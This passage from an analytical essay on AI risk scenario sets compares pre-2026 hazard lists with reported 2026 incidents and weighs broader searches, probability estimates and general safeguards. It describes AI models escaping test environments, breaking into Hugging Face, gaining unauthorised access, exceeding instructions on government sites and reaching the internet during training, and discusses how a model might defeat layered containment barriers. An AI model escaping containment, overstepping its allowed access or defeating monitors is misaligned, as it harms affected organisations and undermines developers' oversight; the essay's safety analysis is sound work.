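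They do this by asking three kinds of questions about each aspect. Suppose the invented hospital uses an AI agent to order fuel for its generators. In a "bottleneck analysis", the planner raises one aspect to the highest level it could plausibly reach and holds everything else fixed. If she picks the agent's connections, she might imagine that the agent can access the generator controls as well as the supplier's website, and ask what could go wrong.

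She next considers harm from competence and from incompetence. A competent agent told to cut costs might let the tank run low while prices are high, just before a storm. An incompetent one might confuse litres with gallons. Last, she looks at pairs of aspects. Permission to pay suppliers and skill at writing persuasive emails may each be harmless, but together they could let a fraudster who has taken over the agent redirect a lot of money. Assessors then trace each route from the system to the eventual harm and estimate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one order of magnitude wide, instead of exact figures.

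The method's main advantage is that it can lead a planner to a hazard they had never heard of. Its weakness, which HAZOP shares, is that a team can fill every box and still give a poor answer in each. Any missing hazard would also be at the lower levels, and the authors accept that nobody can list everything at those levels. A trial like the one at the Danish methanol plant, where engineers counted what each method added, would show how much the taxonomy helps.

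### Old lists and the incidents of 2026

Several incidents disclosed in 2026 allow a small retrospective test. In July, OpenAI said that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during tests, after somebody gave them internet access by mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed an incident in which models under evaluation reached real organisations.

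*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes further cases from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while collecting and posting public information. On 20 September a research model reached the internet during a training run that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models.

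The table compares four of these incidents with scenario sets from before 2026, using the five levels of anticipation applied earlier to Hurricane Katrina.

| Incident | What earlier sets contained | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face | Cyberattacks by AI, with some rules for models in development | Adopted, with a partial match |
| Anthropic models under test gained unauthorised access | Cyberattack and loss of control as domains, and unintended access as a source of hazards | Mentioned |
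| OpenAI agents exceeded instructions on government websites | Loss of control as a domain | Mentioned |
| OpenAI research model reached the internet in training | The same domain | Mentioned, then partly exposed by the July incident |

The old lists score four out of four if a domain counts as a scenario, but at most one if a scenario must be specific enough for an engineer to know what to secure. The perfect score is weak evidence of completeness because the domains were broad enough to include almost any incident involving a capable agent.

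The July break-in, in the first row, involved models that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not require to have special safeguards during development. The framework required them only once a model reached a "Critical" level of capability. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, named Astra as the first model at that level for cybersecurity, and Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had other controls in place, but they failed. The company had anticipated the danger but set the threshold too high, much as TEPCO knew about tsunamis but planned for too small a wave.

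The September incident resembles the hospital's exercises, in which everyone assumed the generators would start. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had strengthened its test security after July, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades were insufficient.

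A fair count must also include scenarios that have not come true. Take six specific ones from before 2026. OpenAI's description of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems has come true as a capability. Meta's scenario, in which AI breaks into a company and steals its secrets without human help, has come true in part. These four have not, at least among the events that anyone has disclosed:

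- AI helps somebody attack with a biological or chemical weapon
- agents that nobody controls attack computers worldwide and kill people
- one power uses military force to stop another from deploying AI
- AI makes AI research five times faster for several months

METR estimates a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, well short of the last of these, although for a different company and against a different baseline. Mowshowitz thinks progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI increasingly takes over AI research. His assessment supports the scenario's forecast of the pace so far, but not its account of what follows.

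If each of the four scenarios that haven't happened had a 5 per cent chance of happening in a year, there would be about an 81 per cent chance that none of them happened that year. The six are also a small selection from all the AI scenarios in print, so the share that came true means little.

The incidents are of almost no use for a Good–Turing estimate, because the result depends on how finely they are categorised. They can be counted as six: three in testing (one each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta), two on government websites and one in training. If they are grouped by where they happened, only the training incident is in a category of its own, so about 17 per cent of future incidents should be of a new kind. With finer categories, every incident is unique and the estimate is 100 per cent.

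### When two lists agree

Comparing two lists might seem more promising because it doesn't require past incidents. The European Commission names four large-scale risks from AI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four: cyberattack, weapons such as biological ones, manipulation and loss of control. The formula for two teams multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the number of items they share. It gives an estimated total of 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 risks, which would mean that neither list is missing any.

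Agreement between OpenAI's framework and the European code doesn't show that their lists of risks are complete, because the lists aren't independent. OpenAI (2026) published the framework to explain how its practices fit emerging laws, including the code, so the lists may agree because OpenAI consulted the code.

Researchers' lists are connected in less obvious ways. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote the Stelling, Ziosi and Jackson papers, and Wisakanto co-wrote the Jackson paper. Many researchers also draw on the AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Using the same catalogue is efficient, but it makes two lists that share it look more complete than they are.

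Suppose one team lists 60 hazards and another lists 50, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 100, and since the teams have found 80 between them, about 20 are missing. But suppose both teams copied 25 of the shared entries from the repository. Without those, the lists have 35 and 25 entries with five in common, which implies 175 hazards outside the copied set. Adding the 25 back gives 200, so about 120 are missing rather than 20. An estimate based on five shared entries is very rough, but the copied entries no longer distort it.

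For this test, each team should write its list before reading any catalogue. One team could be AI researchers and the other people who deal with the consequences, such as fraud investigators, hospital technicians and network operators. Someone outside both teams should match the entries on the two lists. The second team will know less about the newest models, and companies may not want to share what they know. METR disclosed in its assessment of Anthropic that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

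### Wider sets, probabilities or general safeguards

If a company accepts that its scenario set has gaps, it can search for more scenarios, estimate the probabilities of those it has, or build safeguards that don't depend on any particular scenario. It has limited staff and money, so it has to decide how much effort to put into each.

The incidents of 2026 give some support for a wider search. In April, Ziosi and colleagues criticised developers' frameworks for focusing more on what models can do than on their access and surroundings. Three months later, Anthropic's mistake turned out to be about access. Analysts could have checked access arrangements in a few days. But a longer list can also do harm if it misleads readers into thinking it is complete, and somebody has to keep every entry up to date. The case for widening the search would be strong if new teams kept finding hazards that changed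 a decision, and would weaken if several teams with different backgrounds only reworded old ones.

Supporters of probabilities can reply that a list doesn't show which risks to address first. Without some estimate of likelihood, a developer can't compare a common fraud with a rare pandemic, or justify a limit on either. But these estimates are hard to make, because benchmarks show that a capability exists but not how often anyone will use it, and few experts understand both AI and a field such as virology. Some researchers have asked AI models to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues find this promising but also circular, since the estimates would come from the same kind of system that the analysts are judging.

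Trials would provide better evidence for this approach. If a risk model predicts how much AI helps novice hackers, researchers can test the prediction by giving only some novices access to AI. Agreement between separately built models would also help, even if they agreed only on which safeguard does the most good and not on the expected damage. If small changes in the experts' guesses reverse a model's ranking of safeguards, the company should not use that ranking to set a limit.

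General safeguards include isolating a model, monitoring it and being able to stop it. Like a nuclear plant's portable pumps, they can work against a danger that nobody listed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several such safeguards, including a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards protect people only from models that the developer still controls, so they do nothing about a model that anyone can download. They also do little about harm that builds up slowly without setting off an alarm.

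The layers may also fail together, as eleven generators at Fukushima did in a single flood. If three barriers each fail independently one time in a hundred, a model gets past all three one time in a million. But a model that can defeat one barrier may well be able to defeat the next. If it then has an even chance against each of the other two, the overall chance of getting past all three is one in 400.

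A record of live tests would support this approach if capable agents tried to escape containment, any barriers that failed did so for different reasons, and staff who didn't know the test date stopped the agents in time. OpenAI says its strongest models now test its containment continually. Tests by outsiders would be more convincing, because a company that overlooks a gap when building a barrier can overlook it again when checking the barrier.

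Of the three, general safeguards are the best use of a developer's additional money, since stronger isolation would have covered most of the 2026 incidents without anyone having to predict which organisation the agents would reach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but concedes that this is hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Such documents need scenarios in which the safeguards fail. The scenario for the September incident could have been one sentence stating that the model is on the internet and the monitors have not detected this.
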